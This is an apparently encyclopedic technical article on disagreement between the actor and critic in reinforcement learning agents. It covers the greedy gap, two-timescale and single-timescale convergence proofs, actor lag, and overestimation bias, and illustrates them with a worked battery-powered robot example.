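# Disagreement between actor and critic in reinforcement learning agents

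## What actors and critics do, and how they can disagree

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from a numerical reward, without examples of correct behaviour to copy. Many such systems learn both an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The actor learns from the critic's estimates. Although both parts learn from the same reward, an agent can take one action while its critic gives another a higher value. At first sight this looks like akrasia, the philosophers' term for weakness of will, in which a person acts freely and intentionally against their own judgement of what is best. How close the resemblance is depends on what the actor and critic compute and why their outputs differ.

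### Rewards, policies and values

At each time step the agent observes a state (its situation, as far as its inputs show it) and takes an action. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, gives the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The robot's state is its battery level, high or low. When the battery is low, the robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to its base and recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can. If the battery runs out during a search, the robot receives a reward of −3 and someone has to rescue it, after which the battery is high again.

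The agent's objective is the return, the sum of all later rewards with the distant ones counted for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

A policy gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each possible action. Two quantities describe how good a policy is. The state value, V(s), is the expected return from state s if the agent follows the policy. The action value, Q(s,a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. The state value is the average of the action values, weighted by the policy's probabilities. An action value equals the expected reward for the action plus γ times the expected value of the next state.

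Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot collects two cans on average when it searches and one when it waits. A search that starts with a high battery leaves it high two times in three, and a search that starts with a low battery runs it flat four times in five. The robot's policy is to search when the battery is high and wait when it is low, and it takes other actions too rarely to affect the values much. With γ = 0.9, V(low) is 10, the value of waiting forever, and V(high) is 12.5. The action values on a low battery can be calculated from these two values.

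| Action on a low battery | What happens | Q(low, action) |
|---|---|---|
| Recharge | No cans, battery high | 0 + 0.9 × 12.5 = 11.25 |
| Wait | One can, battery still low | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |
| Search | One time in five, two cans and a low battery; otherwise a rescue and a high battery | 0.2 × (2 + 9) + 0.8 × (−3 + 11.25) = 8.8 |

### The learning loop

A real agent does not know these probabilities and has to estimate values while it acts. This is difficult because rewards often come late. *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) describes a system that had to keep a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart. The pole falls after a long run of pushes, and the fall does not show which push caused it. The system, from which the actor-critic design descends, paired two simple neuron-like units. One searched for good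 actions, and the other learned to predict failure and so supplied an evaluation at every step.

Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, credits the critic's learning rule to Sutton's doctoral work and explains that the actor learns only from the critic's evaluation immediately after each action. Because that evaluation already includes a prediction of later reward, the actor's short-sighted learning serves a long-term objective.

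In its simplest modern form the loop has four steps.

1. The actor draws an action a from its probabilities for the present state s. The environment returns a reward r and a next state s′.
2. The agent computes the temporal-difference error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). This is the reward plus the discounted value of where the agent has landed, minus the value the critic had predicted.
3. The critic's estimate moves a small fraction of the way: V(s) becomes V(s) + α·δ, where α is the critic's step size.
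4. The actor's parameters, written θ, move as well: θ becomes θ + β·δ·∇ln π(a|s). Here β is the actor's own step size, π(a|s) is the probability of the action just taken, and ∇ln π(a|s) is the direction in parameter space that makes this action more probable. A positive error therefore raises the action's probability and a negative one lowers it.

(In tasks that come in separate episodes, Sutton and Barto also shrink the actor's step by a factor of γ for each time step since the start.)

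Suppose the robot tries recharging when its battery is low. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 12.5 − 10 = 1.25. With both step sizes at 0.1, V(low) rises from 10 to 10.125. Suppose also that the actor stores a numerical preference for each action, converts the preferences into probabilities with the usual exponential formula, and starts at 98% for waiting and 1% for each alternative. This update raises the probability of recharging from 1% to 1.27%. The result was better than the critic predicted, but the robot still has a nearly 98% chance of waiting the next time its battery is low.

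The actor and critic both learn from the same error. The critic's update moves the error towards zero by making the prediction more accurate, while the actor's update makes actions followed by a positive error more likely. Their step sizes are set separately, so the two can learn at different speeds.

Barto warns that it is misleading to identify the actor with a whole animal and the critic with an outside judge. The critic is also inside the animal, so a disagreement between the two is a mismatch between parts of one system. One animal may contain many such pairs, only some of which control its visible movements.

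### Critics of states and critics of actions

The critic in the loop above estimates only V. It gives a low battery a single value, 10, regardless of the robot's next action, so it cannot rank recharging against waiting before the robot acts. The temporal-difference error evaluates the action afterwards, but it depends partly on luck. If the robot searches on a low battery and the battery lasts, the error is 2 + 9 − 10 = +1, and the actor becomes more likely to search again. Usually the battery dies and the error is −1.75. The errors average −1.2, which shows that searching is a poor choice, but a single error can suggest otherwise.

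Waiting, the robot's habit, has an error of exactly 0. V measures the value of the policy the agent actually follows, so once the critic has learned accurately, its estimates already include the effects of the habit. A settled bad habit therefore produces no negative error. The only sign that it is bad is a positive error when the agent occasionally departs from it and does better.

A critic of actions estimates Q(s,a), so its estimates rank the options before the agent takes any of them. If a V critic is accurate, the average error after each action equals Q(s,a) − V(s), which ranks the actions the same way. For the robot, these averages are 1.25 for recharging, 0 for waiting and −1.2 for searching. An agent with a V critic could work out this ranking in advance if it also had a model of what each action leads to, but the basic loop doesn't include one.

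When there are only a few actions, an agent with a Q critic hardly needs an actor, since it can look up the action with the highest value. But when actions are continuous, as when a robot arm can apply any of infinitely many forces at each joint, checking the value of every one is impractical. Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-Functions*, study the common solution, in which a neural network serves as the actor and outputs one action directly. Training measures how Q would change if that action changed slightly, then adjusts the network so that its output moves toward higher Q. The widely used algorithm DDPG and its successor TD3 both work this way. In such agents, the actor's output can differ from the critic's top-ranked action before the agent acts, and an experimenter can measure by how much.

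In on-policy learning, the agent learns about the policy that is making the decisions, as in the four-step loop. In off-policy learning, it learns about one policy from data produced by another, such as a human expert, a hand-written controller, or earlier versions of the same agent whose experience was stored (as in DDPG and TD3). Sutton and Barto describe off-policy methods as more general but often slower to converge and more variable. They also require coverage, which means that any action the learned policy might take must occur at least sometimes in the data. One standard correction then reweights the data by how likely each policy was to take the action. If the learned policy takes an action with probability 0.6 and the policy behind the data took it with probability 0.2, a return that depends on that choice alone gets a weight of 3.

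Off-policy data lets a Q critic learn about actions that the current actor no longer takes. But when the data contain few examples of an action, the critic estimates its value largely by extrapolating from other cases. The critic's ranking of actions may look equally definite whether its estimates come from many examples or from extrapolation.

### The greedy gap

With a Q critic, the disagreement in a given state has a natural measure:

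greedy gap = max over a of Q(s,a) − Q(s, the actor's action)

It is zero when the actor takes the action the critic rates highest, and positive otherwise. Jain and colleagues call this quantity suboptimality. Their printed formula has "arg max" in place of "max", which must be a slip, because "arg max" gives the action itself and the formula should use the action's value.

When the robot's battery is low, recharging has the highest value, 11.25. The gap is 11.25 − 10 = 1.25 if the actor waits and 2.45 if it searches. If the actor picks its action at random, it makes sense to average the gaps for all the actions, weighting each by the probability that the actor chooses that action.

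An action value assumes that the agent returns to its old policy after one action, so the gap of 1.25 is what the robot would gain by recharging once and then going back to waiting. If it recharged on every low battery, V(low) would rise from 10 to about 13.8, a gain about three times as large as the gap. When the critic's values are exact, switching every state to its best-rated action gains at least as much as the gap, and can gain much more. The gap also scales with the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten makes the gap ten times larger without changing the robot's behavior, so comparing raw gaps between tasks means little.

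### Disagreement that designers intend

A positive gap in the middle of training is normal, and learning depends on it. If a new policy takes, in every state, the action with the highest value under the old policy, it is at least as good as the old policy from every state. Sutton and Barto prove this result, called the policy improvement theorem. If the values are exact and no such switch raises any of them, the old policy is already optimal. Until then, the actor can improve by shifting toward actions that the critic rates above the actor's current choice.

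*Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (Chan, Silva and colleagues, 2021) describes actor-critic training as an approximate version of this procedure, in which the agent repeatedly improves its value estimates somewhat and then moves the policy somewhat towards the actions the critic rates highest. Moving only part of the way helps because the critic's values are estimates, and Chan and colleagues note that jumping straight to the best-rated action can make the agent perform worse.

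Exploration is a second reason. An agent that always took the best-rated action would never find out that it had underrated another. The ε-greedy rule is a simple remedy. The agent usually takes the best-rated action, but with a small probability ε it picks at random from all the actions. With three actions and ε = 0.1, it picks the best-rated action 93.3% of the time and each of the others 3.3% of the time. Applying this rule to the robot's table gives an average gap of about 0.12, even though the policy follows the critic's ranking perfectly.

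Some designers go further and reward randomness by adding a bonus for the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probabilities. The best policy for a given set of action values is then the Boltzmann distribution, in which each action's probability is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ), where the temperature τ sets the bonus's weight. At τ = 1, the robot would recharge 73% of the time, wait 21% and search 6%, for an average gap of about 0.41. At τ = 0.1, it would almost always recharge.

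Exploration often fades during training, but an entropy bonus with a fixed temperature sustains it. An agent trained with such a bonus keeps taking lower-rated actions for as long as it samples from its policy. The robot's gap of 0.41 at τ = 1 is therefore a measure of the temperature setting. For agents of this kind, it is more informative to compare the actor's probabilities with the ones the designers were aiming for.

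### Where the rest of the disagreement comes from

Once exploration and entropy account for their share, a remaining gap can have four different sources, and they call for different remedies.

Actor lag is the delay between a change in the critic's ranking and the matching change in the actor. In the robot example, the actor lagged after a single update, when its probability of recharging had risen from 1% to only 1.27%. At first, the lag prolongs itself, because a policy that recharges once in a hundred visits gives the actor few chances to learn that recharging is good. TD3 deliberately introduces some lag by updating its actor less often than its critic, so that the actor learns from more reliable values. The classical convergence proofs also rely on a critic that learns faster than the actor. If the critic stopped changing while the actor kept training, a gap caused only by lag would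 close.

An actor can also get stuck at a poor action, in which case more training against the same critic does not narrow the gap. For example, if the action is the force on the cart, the critic's values might have a peak of 8 at a gentle push to the left and a peak of 10 at a hard push to the right. Any small change from the lower peak reduces the value, so gradient ascent keeps the actor there, with a gap of 2. Jain and colleagues found value landscapes like this in balancing and hopping tasks where certain ranges of action are unsafe, and they show a TD3 actor at a lower peak of the critic's final landscape. They point out that this problem differs from poor minima in neural-network training, which can often be avoided because the network has so many parameters. The critic's peaks lie in the space of actions, and the task's rewards determine their shape, so a larger actor network does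 not smooth them away.

In large training runs, some machines often gather experience with copies of the policy while others update it. Policy lag is the number of updates the learner has made since it sent out the copy that gathered the data. The newest actor may match the critic exactly while the copy in use takes actions that the critic now rates lower. The gap would then be positive if computed from the recorded actions, but zero if computed from the newest actor.

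The remaining possibility is that the critic is wrong. Suppose a few lucky searches have led it to rate searching on a low battery at 12, when the true value is 8.8. A robot that waits now shows a gap of 2, but closing it would lose 1.2 on average each time the robot searched instead of waiting. If the actor follows the critic and settles on searching, the gap disappears, but people have to rescue the robot four times in five. Training an actor to seek high values makes this outcome more likely than chance would, because the actor tends to find the actions that the critic overrates.

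A large gap can therefore occur when the actor is sensible and the critic is mistaken, and there can be no gap when both are wrong. Checking whether either is right requires outside evidence, such as the returns that follow each action. In a simulator, an experimenter can reset the robot to a low battery a few hundred times, make it search, let it follow its usual policy from there, and average the returns. The average would be near 8.8, which would show that the actor that kept waiting was closer to the truth than its critic.

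## Convergence proofs and the rule that the critic learns faster

Actor lag would disappear if the critic stopped changing, but in an ordinary run the critic keeps changing because it estimates the value of the current policy. Each change in the actor makes these estimates slightly out of date, and each correction to them gives the actor a new direction to move in. The actor and critic may therefore never converge. The oldest way to prove convergence is to require the critic to learn faster than the actor. Later research has examined how much faster the critic has to be, and whether it has to be faster at all.

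### Two timescales

Konda and Tsitsiklis (1999) analysed algorithms in which the critic learns on a faster timescale than the actor. Their critic is linear. It describes each situation by a fixed list of numbers, called features, and its estimate is a weighted sum of them, so it has only the weights to learn. Both learners take smaller and smaller steps as training goes on. If αₙ is the critic's step size at update n and βₙ is the actor's, the standard conditions are:

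- Σαₙ = ∞ and Σβₙ = ∞
- Σ(αₙ² + βₙ²) < ∞
- βₙ/αₙ → 0

Because each sequence sums to infinity, both learners can move as far as they need to from a bad starting point. Each update also depends partly on chance, such as the robot's occasional successful search on a low battery, which adds variance proportional to the square of the step size. If the squares have a finite sum, the total variance from the remaining updates shrinks towards zero. Step sizes of 1/n satisfy both conditions, while a constant step size of 0.1 satisfies only the first.

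The ratio condition separates the two speeds. If the critic's step size is αₙ = n^(−0.6) and the actor's is βₙ = n^(−0.9), then after a million updates they are about 0.00025 and 0.000004. The critic then needs some 4,000 more updates for its steps to add up to 1, which is roughly enough to replace two-thirds of an old estimate with new information. Over those updates the actor's steps add up to 0.016, so the policy barely changes while the critic evaluates it. The ratio of the critic's step size to the actor's keeps growing as training continues.

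*Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin, 2022) describes the actor as "quasi-static" from the critic's side and the critic as "quasi-equilibrated" from the actor's side. A proof can therefore handle the learners one at a time. It first shows that the critic converges to the values of a fixed policy, then shows that the actor improves if the critic always has the current policy's values. The scheme approximates policy iteration, the classical method that evaluates a policy completely, improves it, and repeats.

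The ratio can fall very slowly and still satisfy the theorem. For example, Bhatnagar and colleagues list step sizes of 1/(n+1) for the faster learner and 1/((n+2) log(n+2)) for the slower. After a million updates, the slower learner's step size is still about a fourteenth of the faster one's. TD3 gives the critic a similar advantage by updating the actor less often, but the advantage is a constant factor, so it does not meet the ratio condition.

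### Features that fit the actor

A critic that has converged can still be wrong, because its features may be unable to represent the true values. Konda and Tsitsiklis showed that the features should span a subspace that depends on the actor's parameterization. In 2000, Richard Sutton and three colleagues published a closely related result, the compatible-features condition, which specifies when an approximate critic still gives the actor the exact gradient.

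The exact gradient of the expected return is proportional to the average of Q(s,a)·∇ln π(a|s) over the states and actions the policy visits. Suppose the critic uses the actor's ∇ln π as its features, so that f(s,a) = w·∇ln π(a|s), and its weights w minimize the average squared difference between f and Q over the same visits. At that minimum, the average of (Q − f)·∇ln π is zero, so replacing Q with f leaves the gradient unchanged.

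A critic can meet this condition and still rank the actions wrongly. Suppose an actor can push a cart left, leave it alone or push it right, and the true values of these actions are 0, 5 and 1. The actor has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities for the three actions are proportional to e^(−θ), 1 and e^θ. At θ = 0 the actions are equally likely, and the best-fitting compatible critic assigns them values of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. It ranks the right push highest, although leaving the cart alone is worth five times as much. The critic's values still give the exact gradient, 1/3, because to first order, changing θ from 0 shifts probability only between the left and right pushes.

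If training continues, this actor stops at θ ≈ 0.33, where the gradient is zero. It leaves the cart alone 32% of the time and earns 2.06 on average. Leaving the cart alone every time would earn 5, but no value of θ allows that. A critic with the exact value of each action would show an average greedy gap of 2.94. The compatible critic has a weight of zero here, so it rates all three actions equally and shows no gap.

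The 2.94 is missing because the actor cannot express the best choice, not because of lag or a lower peak in the critic's values. The measured gap also depends on the critic's purpose, since a compatible critic gives accurate gradients but need not rank actions correctly.

Most current agents don't meet the condition. Wen, Kumar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient* that a critic with a nonlinear parameterization, such as a neural network, violates it. They add that practical critics are also biased and do not train to convergence between actor updates.

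### How many samples the proofs ask for

The classical theorems guarantee that learning eventually settles, but they don't bound how long it takes. In *A Finite-Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor-Critic Methods*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) gave what they describe as the first bound on the number of samples a two-timescale algorithm needs. They studied nearly the same four-step loop as the robot's, except that it measures rewards against their long-run average instead of discounting them. They analyzed convergence to a stationary point, a policy at which the gradient of the average reward is zero. They proved that the squared length of the gradient falls below ε after about ε^(−2.5) samples, so making ε ten times smaller requires about 316 times as many samples.

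The proof allows samples to come from one continuous run, as they do in practice, whereas some earlier proofs assumed that each sample was drawn independently. It also assumes that the critic is linear, that the number of actions is finite, and that the critic's learning problem has a single solution under every policy the actor might reach.

Most agents used in practice keep the actor's and critic's step sizes in a roughly constant ratio, a setting that theorists call single-timescale. Di Castro and Meir gave an early convergence proof for this setting in *A Convergent Online Single Time Scale Actor Critic Algorithm* (2010), but they showed only that the agent ends up in a neighbourhood of a solution. The size of that neighbourhood depends on the algorithm's settings.

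Fu, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Single-Timescale Actor-Critic Provably Finds Globally Optimal Policy*, explain that this case is harder because the actor moves before the critic has finished evaluating the policy, so the actor's direction stays biased however long training lasts. Their proof uses discounting to limit the effect of this bias. Each critic update recomputes every value from the next reward plus the discounted old estimate, which shrinks the error to at most γ times its previous size if the policy stays the same. At γ = 0.9, an error of 10 falls below 1 within 22 such updates. The actor keeps changing the values the critic is estimating, but if they change slowly enough, the accumulated bias stays limited. After K iterations, the policy's expected return is within a constant times 1/√K of the best, so halving this bound takes four times as many iterations.

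Chen and Zhao (2022), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic*, analysed a version closer to practice, with one sample per update and all the data from a single run. They bound the critic's error, the length of the actor's gradient and the error in the average-reward estimate in terms of one another, rather than proving convergence first for the critic and then for the actor. They prove that all three shrink together if the ratio of actor step to critic step stays below a certain constant. The critic can thus be faster by a fixed factor, and the ratio doesn't have to approach zero. The number of samples needed falls to about ε^(−2). They argue that the two-timescale rule is inefficient because it slows the actor artificially.

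Their guarantee concerns a stationary policy, which may fall short of the best one. *On the Convergence of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic* (Kumar, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent comes within ε of the best possible return after about ε^(−3) samples. The proof assumes a finite number of states, a separate stored value for each state and action, and a softmax actor, which, like the robot's, stores a preference for each action. The two step sizes shrink at the same rate, k^(−2/3) at update k.

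| Proof | Actor step relative to critic step | Critic | Guarantee | Samples, leaving out logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Ratio goes to zero | Linear | Squared gradient below ε | ε^(−2.5) |
| Fu and colleagues | Comparable | Linear or deep network | Return within ε of the best | ε^(−4), or ε^(−2) if data are reused |
| Chen and Zhao | Constant ratio | Linear | Squared gradient below ε | ε^(−2) |
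| Kumar and colleagues | Constant ratio | Table | Return within ε of the best | ε^(−3) |

The exponents can be compared only between rows with the same guarantee. Under the conditions that Kumar and colleagues use, a squared gradient norm of ε implies a shortfall in return of about √ε. An algorithm that needs ε^(−2) samples to bring the squared gradient norm down to ε therefore needs ε^(−4) to bring the shortfall down to ε, so reaching that shortfall with ε^(−3) samples is an improvement.

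*Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* (2026) adds momentum to the single-timescale method. It cites earlier proofs that no algorithm can achieve a sample complexity better than ε^(−2), and its title claims to reach that optimum. *A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2026) keeps the timescales separate and bounds the probability of a large error, whereas most finite-time results bound the average error.

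### Actor lag with a perfect critic

These rates describe how training time grows as the target gets stricter, but they omit large constant factors. A small example shows how long an actor can lag even when its critic makes no errors.

Suppose a problem has one state and two actions, worth 1 and 0, and the critic knows both values exactly. Let z be a softmax actor's preference for the better action minus its preference for the other. Then z is the log-odds of the better action, which the actor chooses with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The expected reward is also p, and its derivative is p(1 − p) with respect to the better action's preference and −p(1 − p) with respect to the other's. An exact gradient step with step size 1 therefore raises z by 2p(1 − p).

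| Starting log-odds | Starting probability of the better action | Rise in log-odds at the first step | Steps to pass even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 11.9% | 0.21 | 7 |
| −5 | 0.67% | 0.013 | 81 |
| −10 | 0.0045% | 0.00009 | about 11,000 |

(An actor that stores the log-odds as a single parameter moves half as far at each step, and needs 12 and 161 steps in the first two cases.)

The gradient is scaled by the action's probability p, so updates barely raise p for an action that the actor almost never takes, however highly the critic rates it. Lowering the starting value by one unit makes the actor take about 2.7 times as long to favor the better action. For most of that time, the better action's probability changes little. Starting from −5, it is still only 1.4% after 40 steps. The average greedy gap stays close to 1 for most of the run and then falls quickly.

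The same example shows that a stationary-point guarantee may give little information about the gap. At log-odds of −5, the squared length of the gradient is about 0.00009. For ε = 0.0001, this policy already meets the target set by Wu and colleagues and by Chen and Zhao, although it takes the worse action 99.3% of the time. Kumar and colleagues use the gradient to bound the shortfall, with an inequality that divides by the lowest probability the actor gives the best action at any point in training. When that probability is 0.0067, the bound is 1.4, which is uninformative because the shortfall in this problem cannot exceed 1.

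With three or more actions, a gradient step can even make the best action less likely. Suppose the values are 1, 0.9 and 0, and the actor's probabilities are 1%, 50% and 49%. One exact gradient step of size 1 raises the second action to 61% and lowers the best action to 0.98%. The second action is nearly as good and fifty times as likely, so its preference rises much more. Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2022), in *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, prove that softmax policy gradients can behave this way. They follow earlier work in calling the effect a "gravity well", because the policy moves towards a suboptimal action and then leaves it slowly. Exact softmax gradients still reach the best policy eventually, under the conditions of several proofs they cite.

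When an actor starts at −5, the cause is often its own earlier training. The best action now depends on what the agent will do later, so the critic's ranking of actions can reverse when behaviour in later states improves. Laroche and Tachet des Combes therefore study how long an actor takes to unlearn a preference. They apply n updates in favour of one of two actions, reverse the values, and count the updates needed to restore the original policy. The ordinary policy gradient needs at least n. In the example above, about 77 wrong updates take the actor from even odds to −5, and it needs 81 correct ones to return to even odds.

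Shrinking step sizes make this worse. If they fall as 1/√t, undoing n updates takes at least 3n − 4√n + 1 more updates, which is 261 when n is 100. The convergence theorems require shrinking steps, so a condition that helps guarantee that an actor converges also slows its recovery from early mistakes.

Chains of decisions multiply the delay. In an artificial case that Laroche and Tachet des Combes call the domino setting, the correct choice in each state becomes visible only after the actor has corrected its choice in the next state. With ten states, policy gradient updates need at least 512 steps. They acknowledge that this setting exaggerates the problem, because its rewards must grow exponentially with the number of states. They also ran simulations in which an agent could walk along a chain to a large reward or jump off early for a smaller one. Policy gradient updates were again much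 slower than the alternatives, and the difference grew with the length of the chain.

One alternative is the cross-entropy update, which trains the actor to predict the critic's top-rated action and ignores how much better that action is. With a step size of 1, at most 7 opposite updates undo 77 earlier ones. But an actor that changes this quickly also follows the critic's mistakes. In randomly generated problems with 100 states and noisy transitions, the cross-entropy updates performed worst when the actor learned mostly from its own behaviour, because the critic's estimates kept fluctuating. They did much better when half of the actor's updates used data from a separate exploring policy, which helped to fix bad estimates quickly. Some lag is therefore useful when the critic is unreliable, though it only does harm in the two-action example.

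### Reversing the speeds

Two-timescale proofs work by letting one learner settle while the other barely changes, so the fast learner could in principle be the actor. Bhatnagar and colleagues reverse the step sizes and call the result critic-actor. The actor can then find the best action under the current values before those values change, and the critic moves its estimate slightly towards that action's value. This approximates value iteration, a classical method that repeatedly replaces each state's value with the value of its best action, without fully evaluating any policy.

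When the robot's battery is low, its critic starts with V(low) = 10, the value of always waiting. Under the usual rule, the critic would keep its estimate near the value of the robot's current mixture of actions while the actor shifted slowly towards recharging. In critic-actor, the robot would switch almost completely to recharging while V(low) was still near 10, and only then would the estimate start to rise towards 11.25 and beyond.

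Bhatnagar and colleagues prove convergence for a critic that stores a separate value for each state. They also limit the size of the actor's preferences, which keeps the policy from becoming fully deterministic and leaves it slightly short of optimal. Raising the limit makes this gap as small as desired. In simulations with up to 10,000 states, critic-actor was about as accurate as actor-critic for similar computing time. *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025) later reduced critic-actor's sample requirement to ε^(−2), matching Chen and Zhao's single-timescale method.

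Requiring the critic to learn faster is one way to obtain convergence, but there are at least two others. Separating the actor's and critic's timescales still has an advantage, according to *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms*, which cites earlier work for the claim that the single-timescale algorithm is not guaranteed to be stable with probability 1. The finite-time bounds mostly concern averages over many runs, and an average can be good even if an occasional run goes badly.

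The order of updates matters too. In 1993, Ronald Williams and Leemon Baird studied this in agents that store exact tables and know how their environment works, so noise plays no part. Such an agent can fail to converge if it updates values and actions one state at a time in an irregular order. Policy improvement is guaranteed when all the values belong to one policy. With an irregular order, different entries in the table reflect different past policies, so a switch that looks like an improvement may not be one. The agent does converge if its starting values are pessimistic, meaning that recomputing any of them under the starting policy would not lower it. With γ = 0.9 and no reward below −3, the robot could start every value at −30.

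### What the usual actor update leaves out

Slow learning and bad ordering are problems of timing. Wen and colleagues isolate an error that remains at a single moment, when the actor takes a step using an imperfect critic. The usual update takes the formula for the exact policy gradient and puts the critic's estimate where the true action value should be. They prove that what it misses depends on the critic's residual:

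δ(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·E[Q(s′,a′)] − Q(s,a)

The residual is the expected temporal-difference error for an action. It is zero wherever the critic's estimate is consistent with its own estimates one step later. The exact gradient differs from the usual update by the derivative, with respect to the actor's parameters, of the average residual over the states and actions the policy visits, with the residuals held fixed. The usual update therefore ignores how a change in the policy affects how often the agent visits states and actions where the critic is inconsistent.

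The missing term has the form of a policy gradient with the residual in place of the reward. Wen and colleagues therefore correct for it with a second critic, which learns the expected discounted sum of future residuals, and the actor follows the sum of the two critics. Suppose the robot's critic gives searching on a low battery a value of 12 when the true value is 8.8, and all its other values are correct. The residual for searching is 8.8 − 12 = −3.2. Once the second critic has learned this, the two critics sum to 8.8 and the actor no longer moves towards searching.

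In a small maze of four rooms, the corrected method learned faster than the alternatives. The usual update reached a similar final return but needed over 150,000 more steps. Adding the correction to soft actor-critic, a widely used off-policy algorithm with an entropy bonus, also let it learn from fewer samples on all three simulated control tasks tested. However, there were only three runs per method in the maze and five in the control tasks, where the method worked well only with a limit on the size of the residuals. The same experiments give some practical support to the old rule that the critic should learn faster, because soft actor-critic did consistently better with ten critic updates per actor update than with the usual one.

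### Leader and follower

The actor's update also does not account for how the critic will respond to it. Game theorists model such situations as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and anticipates how a follower will react. Bhatnagar and colleagues note that two-timescale actor-critic fits this model, with the slow actor as leader and the fast critic as follower.

Wen and colleagues computed the actor's gradient, accounting for how changes to the actor alter the critic's best response. They showed that this gradient equals the true policy gradient if the critic stores a separate value for every state-action pair and trains on the pairs that the current policy visits, and if every pair has some chance of occurring. These conditions did not hold in the control tasks, where the method did about as well as ordinary soft actor-critic.

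Prakash, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients*, attribute such disappointing results to a numerical problem. Computing the indirect effect requires inverting a very large matrix of second derivatives, and the usual approximation becomes unstable when that matrix is close to singular. They use a more stable approximation and let the critic take many steps for each actor step. Their algorithm matched or beat PPO, one of the most widely used actor-critic methods, on a range of control tasks. They also prove that it converges to a point that satisfies the necessary conditions for a local solution of the game. The rates they derive again require the critic to learn much faster than the actor.

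They illustrate the need for a leader with a single-step decision problem. When actor and critic update simultaneously, each reacting to the other's last position, they circle the solution without reaching it. In the simulation, this happens even when the critic has the larger step size. The cycle disappears when the actor accounts for the critic's response. The simulation shows that a faster critic alone is not always enough in practice. It does not refute the two-timescale theorems, which concern the limit and hold only under their own assumptions.

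### Where the assumptions and working agents part

Nearly all these proofs require the critic to be linear or a table. With a linear critic, the squared error is bowl-shaped and, as long as the features are not redundant, has a single lowest point for each policy, so there is a definite point for the critic to settle at. A neural network's error can have many low points, and the one that training reaches may depend on the policies the critic evaluated earlier. Fu and colleagues cover deep networks, but only those with a suitably chosen architecture and far more parameters than the data require. Their result is evidence that linearity is not essential, but it does not cover the networks that most agents use.

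The assumption about exploration is harder to reconcile with the purpose of training. Chen and Zhao require the critic's learning problem to be solvable under every policy the actor could adopt, and they note that in the tabular case this holds if the policy can explore all states and actions. An actor that is learning well tends to stop exploring. As its probabilities for inferior actions approach zero, the critic stops getting data about them. A greedy gap of zero at the end of training may then mean only that the critic never learned the value of the abandoned actions.

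*Achieving ε⁻² Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions* (2026) relaxes this requirement. It assumes that a policy with enough exploration exists, but the agent never has to follow that policy during training. The method keeps a single timescale, trains the critic on off-policy data, and still needs only about ε^(−2) samples. But off-policy updates can make the critic's estimates grow without limit, a problem that on-policy learning largely avoids and that the proof has to address.

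## Mathematical accounts of overestimation and off-policy divergence

An actor trained to maximize its critic's value estimates tends to choose actions whose values the critic overestimates, even if the critic's errors are positive as often as negative. When the critic learns from another policy's data, its errors can also compound and grow without limit.

### The maximum of noisy estimates

Suppose ten actions are all truly worth 0, and the critic's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54, so the critic overestimates the value of the highest-rated action by that much on average. The average overestimate is about 0.56 with two actions and 2.5 with a hundred.

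This effect is called maximisation bias. Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz analysed it in 1993 for Q-learning, which has an action-value critic but no separate actor. Q-learning trains its critic towards r + γ·max Q(s′,a′), so any overestimate of the best next action's value raises the target. For errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, Thrun and Schwartz showed that each target is too high by up to γε(m − 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of actions. With ten actions, ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 0.74.

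Thrun and Schwartz attributed the errors to function approximators that were not flexible enough. In 2010 Hado van Hasselt showed that noise in the environment can cause the same bias even when the critic stores values in a table. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) then proved that the bias can arise whatever the source of the errors. Suppose all m actions in a state have the same true value, and the estimates are right on average across the actions but have a mean squared error of C. The highest estimate is then too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), which is 1/3 for ten actions and C = 1. The errors need not be independent, or even random. In one demonstration, van Hasselt and colleagues fitted a polynomial for each of ten equally good actions to exact, noise-free values at a few states. The highest of the ten curves lay above the true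 value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial passed through every sample but made larger errors between them, which increased the overestimation.

The bias is greatest when all the actions are equally good, which is the case *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) uses to define it. Suppose the robot has a low battery and compares only recharging (worth 11.25) and waiting (worth 10), and both estimates have unit normal errors. The higher estimate is then 0.15 above 11.25 on average. If the two actions were worth the same, the bias would be 0.56.

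More data reduces overestimation slowly. *ADDQ* (2025) gives a lower bound for Q-learning in a simple problem with k actions and normally distributed rewards of standard deviation σ. After n episodes, the expected overestimation is at least of order σ√(k log k)/√n for every action-selection rule that explores enough. Halving this bound takes four times as many episodes.

Overestimating every value by the same amount does no harm, since adding 5 to every value leaves the ranking unchanged. Van Hasselt and colleagues argue that real overestimates differ between states and actions, and that bootstrapping, which updates each value estimate using estimates for later states, then spreads false information about which states are better.

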